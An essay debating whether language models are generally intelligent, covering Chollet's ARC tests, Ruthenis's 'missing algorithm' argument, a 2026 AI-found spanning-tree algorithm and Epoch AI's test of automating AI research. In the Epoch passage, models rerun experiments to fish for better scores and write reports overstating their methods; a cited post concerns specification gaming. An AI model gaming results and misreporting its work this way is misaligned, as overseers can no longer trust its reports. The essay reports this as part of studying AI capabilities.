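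1. A trained network is a fixed store of patterns, and using it amounts to looking things up.
2. Looking things up works only in situations close to the stored ones.
3. Intelligence is the ability to deal with new situations efficiently.

A network can therefore have many skills without being intelligent, and in his view no collection of such skills adds up to general intelligence.

Chollet gives the example of landing a rocket on the moon. A network would need at least tens of thousands of trial launches, while people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few. He measures intelligence by how wide a range of new situations a system can handle, relative to its experience and built-in knowledge. By this measure, a chess program that beats the world champion may have hardly any intelligence.

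Chollet's main example for the first premise is addition. He writes that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums still makes mistakes because a chain of smooth transformations is poorly suited to discrete rules such as carrying. But the small transformers that Quirke and colleagues trained add almost perfectly by working out the carries. They needed a great many sums to learn this, which supports Chollet's point about efficiency but not the claim that a network can only look things up.

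Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel hold a similar view. They compare networks to databases and write that both "exclusively house data". A computer scientist who writes as kripken replied to them in a June 2026 essay, using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing a system, which are what it is for, what algorithm it uses and how it is physically built. We know what a language model is for and how it is physically built, but much of the algorithm it uses is still unknown.

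kripken accepts that a network can be described as compressed data, but points out that compression requires an algorithm. Suppose that a chess network sees far more games than it can store, and ends up judging positions by counting pieces, with three points for a knight and five for a rook. This compresses the games drastically, since any two boards with the same pieces get the same score. It is also a rule for judging boards that nobody has ever played. Calling the network a store of data doesn't tell us whether it can cope with new positions, because that depends on how it compresses the old ones.

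Large enough networks can in principle run any algorithm, but kripken says we don't know whether training can find all of them. The essay doesn't claim that language models are intelligent.

The same reply applies to the claim that a network contains "only heuristics". In Llama 3.1 8B, a few neurons that each track something simple perform much of the addition, both in ordinary sums and in calculations with months and weekdays. Simple parts can therefore combine into something more general, though in this case it is still only addition.

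Chollet's "kaleidoscope hypothesis" is that nearly everything we meet is a new combination of a fairly small number of basic ideas. If so, a system with a large store of ideas could handle many new problems, provided it could recombine those ideas when it met each problem. He thinks that ordinary language models can't do this. But a model that writes out its reasoning can feed the result of one stored routine into another, so this limit may not apply to reasoning models even if it applies to a single forward pass.

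Chollet largely accepts this. His first ARC-AGI test, from 2019, gives a system a few pairs of grids. The system must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. By his estimate, language models without extended reasoning were scaled up about 50,000 times between 2019 and 2025, but their scores rose only from 0% to around 10%. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $20,000. Chollet called this the first sign of genuine fluid intelligence, the ability to think through a new problem, but objected that solving puzzles at such expense was inefficient.

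Newer models have since done well on a test that also measures efficiency. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a model to explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them. In the announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

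This is strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot handle anything new. It doesn't show how Astra would score on Chollet's measure, which also takes into account what a system learned beforehand. Astra was trained on far more text than any person has read, and training on similar puzzles can raise a score without making a model better at anything else.

### A missing algorithm

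For Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, the question isn't how many skills a model has. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Ruthenis argues that general intelligence is one particular algorithm:

1. The algorithm takes any concept, including one that the system has just formed, and uses it to plan.
2. A system either has this algorithm or doesn't.
3. Language models have a huge collection of ready-made routines, but no means of making new ones.

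Language models are therefore not generally intelligent, however well they write about reasoning, and making them larger is unlikely to change that. This matters to Ruthenis because safety methods developed on systems without the algorithm might fail on the first system that has it.

A person who had forgotten noughts and crosses could read the rules, think for an hour, and then easily beat an opponent who moved at random. She wouldn't need hundreds of practice games, since she could see from the rules that the centre square is valuable. Ruthenis thinks this requires a planner that can work with the new concept at once.

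A language model can also handle something new, such as a variable called "vulpnftj". Ruthenis supposes that the model has a routine for equations with a blank for the variable's name, and fills in the blank. A more general routine might cover equations of any kind, and a still more general one might cover mathematical reasoning. With enough of these routines, a model could deal with almost any prompt without forming a concept of its own. Text about how people form concepts would give it one more routine, for talking about concept formation. This is close to Yudkowsky's complaint in *Artificial Addition* that typing in more facts about sums never produces a machine that adds.

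That last step is weaker than it was in 2023, because Cook and colleagues' models learned to run functions they had seen only as code, after training that included running other functions. Nobody has shown anything similar for an algorithm that forms new concepts, partly because nobody has written down such an algorithm.

Commenters on the post questioned whether there is any such threshold. Ruthenis compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program given enough time and memory, which a system either has or lacks. One commenter replied that very simple systems are Turing-complete, and that what they can do beyond that depends on the programs people find for them. The networks with random weights that Lewandowski and colleagues studied, for example, were universal but had no practical use. The same commenter suggested that people pulled ahead of other animals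 because language let them build up knowledge over generations, and that this took no new algorithm.

Ruthenis replied that Turing-completeness is only a precondition, and that a system also needs a planner that can use whatever concepts it forms. Ruthenis added that language would be of little use to a species without such a planner. The commenter thought that language and culture alone were a simpler explanation. Neither described an observation that would settle the disagreement.

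Another commenter found it strange to give GPT-4 a zero for general intelligence, and suggested comparing it to the sum of a geometric series,

a + ar + ar² + … = a / (1 − r)

The sum a + ar + ar² + … grows from 2a to 10a as r rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and it becomes infinite when r reaches 1. Suppose, for illustration, that r is the average number of further useful ideas that each new idea leads to. A small, gradual improvement could then have a sudden and enormous effect without any new algorithm.

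The third premise is hard to test. If a model plays a newly invented game well, Ruthenis says, the game may just be close to games it already knows. Inventing a new field of science would be proof, but only a system far more intelligent than people could do that on request. A system that had only just acquired the algorithm might also rely on its old routines for a while, and so look much like a system without the algorithm. These warnings are reasonable, but they also mean hardly any ordinary success could count against the theory.

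Ruthenis gives one piece of evidence that later events could overturn. In 2023, the models had made no scientific breakthroughs, and their ideas still seemed "stale".

### What models discovered in 2026, and what they didn't

Suppose a company wants to connect a thousand towns by cable and knows what each possible link would cost. The cheapest set of links that connects every town is called a minimum spanning tree. One well-known way to find it is to sort the links by price and add them one at a time, starting with the cheapest and skipping any that join towns already connected. Sorting makes this slightly slower than linear time, in which twice as many links would take twice as long. A linear-time method that makes random choices has existed since 1995, but for decades no one could find a linear-time method that works without them.

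On November 23, 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such an algorithm. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". According to a blog post that month by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the three verified, simplified and clarified the result.

The model can't have recalled this algorithm from its training data, because nobody had found it yet. That makes an unsolved problem a better test for recall than base nine or a random procedure. The result also shows that at least one model does more than solve "already solved problems". It appears to conflict with Zhang's prediction that performance will fall sharply when a task requires discovering an algorithm, though that prediction was about models without written reasoning.

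Ruthenis could still say that Astra combined routines it already had. Perhaps it did, but mathematicians also work largely by combining known techniques. If a discovery of this kind doesn't count as forming a new idea, we need another way to recognise when a system or a person has formed one.

A single discovery is weak evidence of general ability. Mathematical proofs can be checked, so a model can make many bad attempts without harm. We also can't tell from published successes how often models try open problems and fail.

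*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test run by the research group Epoch AI. Its fixed target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent training technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. They had to invent a technique that would improve on a strong existing method.

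| Model | What it knew about SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | Nothing | No real improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Had probably read the paper in training | Highest score, using a partial version of SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Had probably read the paper in training | Tried SDPO but gave up after several bad results |

Sol's figure would be 35% on a generous reading, but Owen and Bye adjusted it because Sol's method slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. The two newer models did better than the first two but still fell short of the original paper. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper's text.

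The models that knew about SDPO are the most relevant here, because if the first two had failed only for lack of the idea, supplying it should have closed the gap. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. The same gap appears in the Tower of Hanoi when the algorithm is in the prompt, although here the procedure takes a researcher weeks and its steps are much less clearly defined.

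Sol and Fable 5 also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so it could evidently distinguish them from real progress. Both models then wrote reports that made their methods look newer and more useful than they were.

The test used only one target, a technique that had already worked well enough to publish. Many human teams with the same computing time and no knowledge of SDPO would probably have fallen short of it too. Results may also vary with the task. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports on a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 mostly made small adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule, while Fable introduced new ideas.

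A model can excel in one field and still be weak at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the organisation's standard for employees. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind the spanning-tree algorithm. Chen and colleagues could fairly reply that a brilliant mathematician might also do badly in the first week of a job at Epoch AI.

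The mathematician would normally improve with practice, and until recently models hardly did. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models, Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, got much better at a board game over ten plays, which no earlier model had managed. Ruthenis might see this as an early sign of the missing algorithm, and the commenters might see it as another step in gradual improvement, but ten plays of one game are too little evidence to show which view is right.

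### A model that stops in 1911

Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether a model can make a discovery rather than only know about one. He suggests training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (*The Free Press Journal*, October 2026).

A current model can explain general relativity and write out its equations, but its training text included thousands of textbooks that do the same. If that text had stopped in 1911, it would have included special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. It could also have included the mathematics of curved spaces that Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had set out by 1901 and that Einstein later used. The model would have had to discover that this mathematics could describe gravity.

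The date allows an unusually clear check. In a 1911 paper, Einstein calculated that the sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity gives about 1.75. A model that answered 0.83 might be repeating the 1911 paper, much as GPT-4 could give the base-ten answer to a sum in base nine. A model that derived 1.75 from its own theory could not be recalling the answer, and it could not have fitted the theory to a measurement, since astronomers first measured the effect in 1919.

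Mercury's orbit would be a less reliable check. Astronomers already knew in 1911 that the orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, so a model could adjust a bad theory to fit that number.

Keeping later knowledge out would be difficult. A scanned book from 1905 may have a preface from 1950, and a misdated article could reveal the answer. Developers would also have to avoid training the model's reasoning on modern physics problems. Even the question could reveal too much. It could ask for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity, since physicists of the time already recognised that problem, but asking the model to describe gravity as the curvature of spacetime would reveal the main idea.

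Failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model is trained on, so the model might be weak for lack of training data. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity, despite being generally intelligent. Testing for easier discoveries from the following years would be more informative, because a model could succeed at some and fail at others.

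Epoch AI's test works the same way on a smaller scale, using a method that the first two models had not been trained on. It was much cheaper because nobody had to train a new model, but it went out of date within months, when newer models arrived that had probably been trained on the paper. A 1911 model would never have that problem, but it would be a different network from the ones people use, so its success would only show what this kind of training can produce. To learn whether its own model could make discoveries, a company would still have to give that model an unsolved problem.
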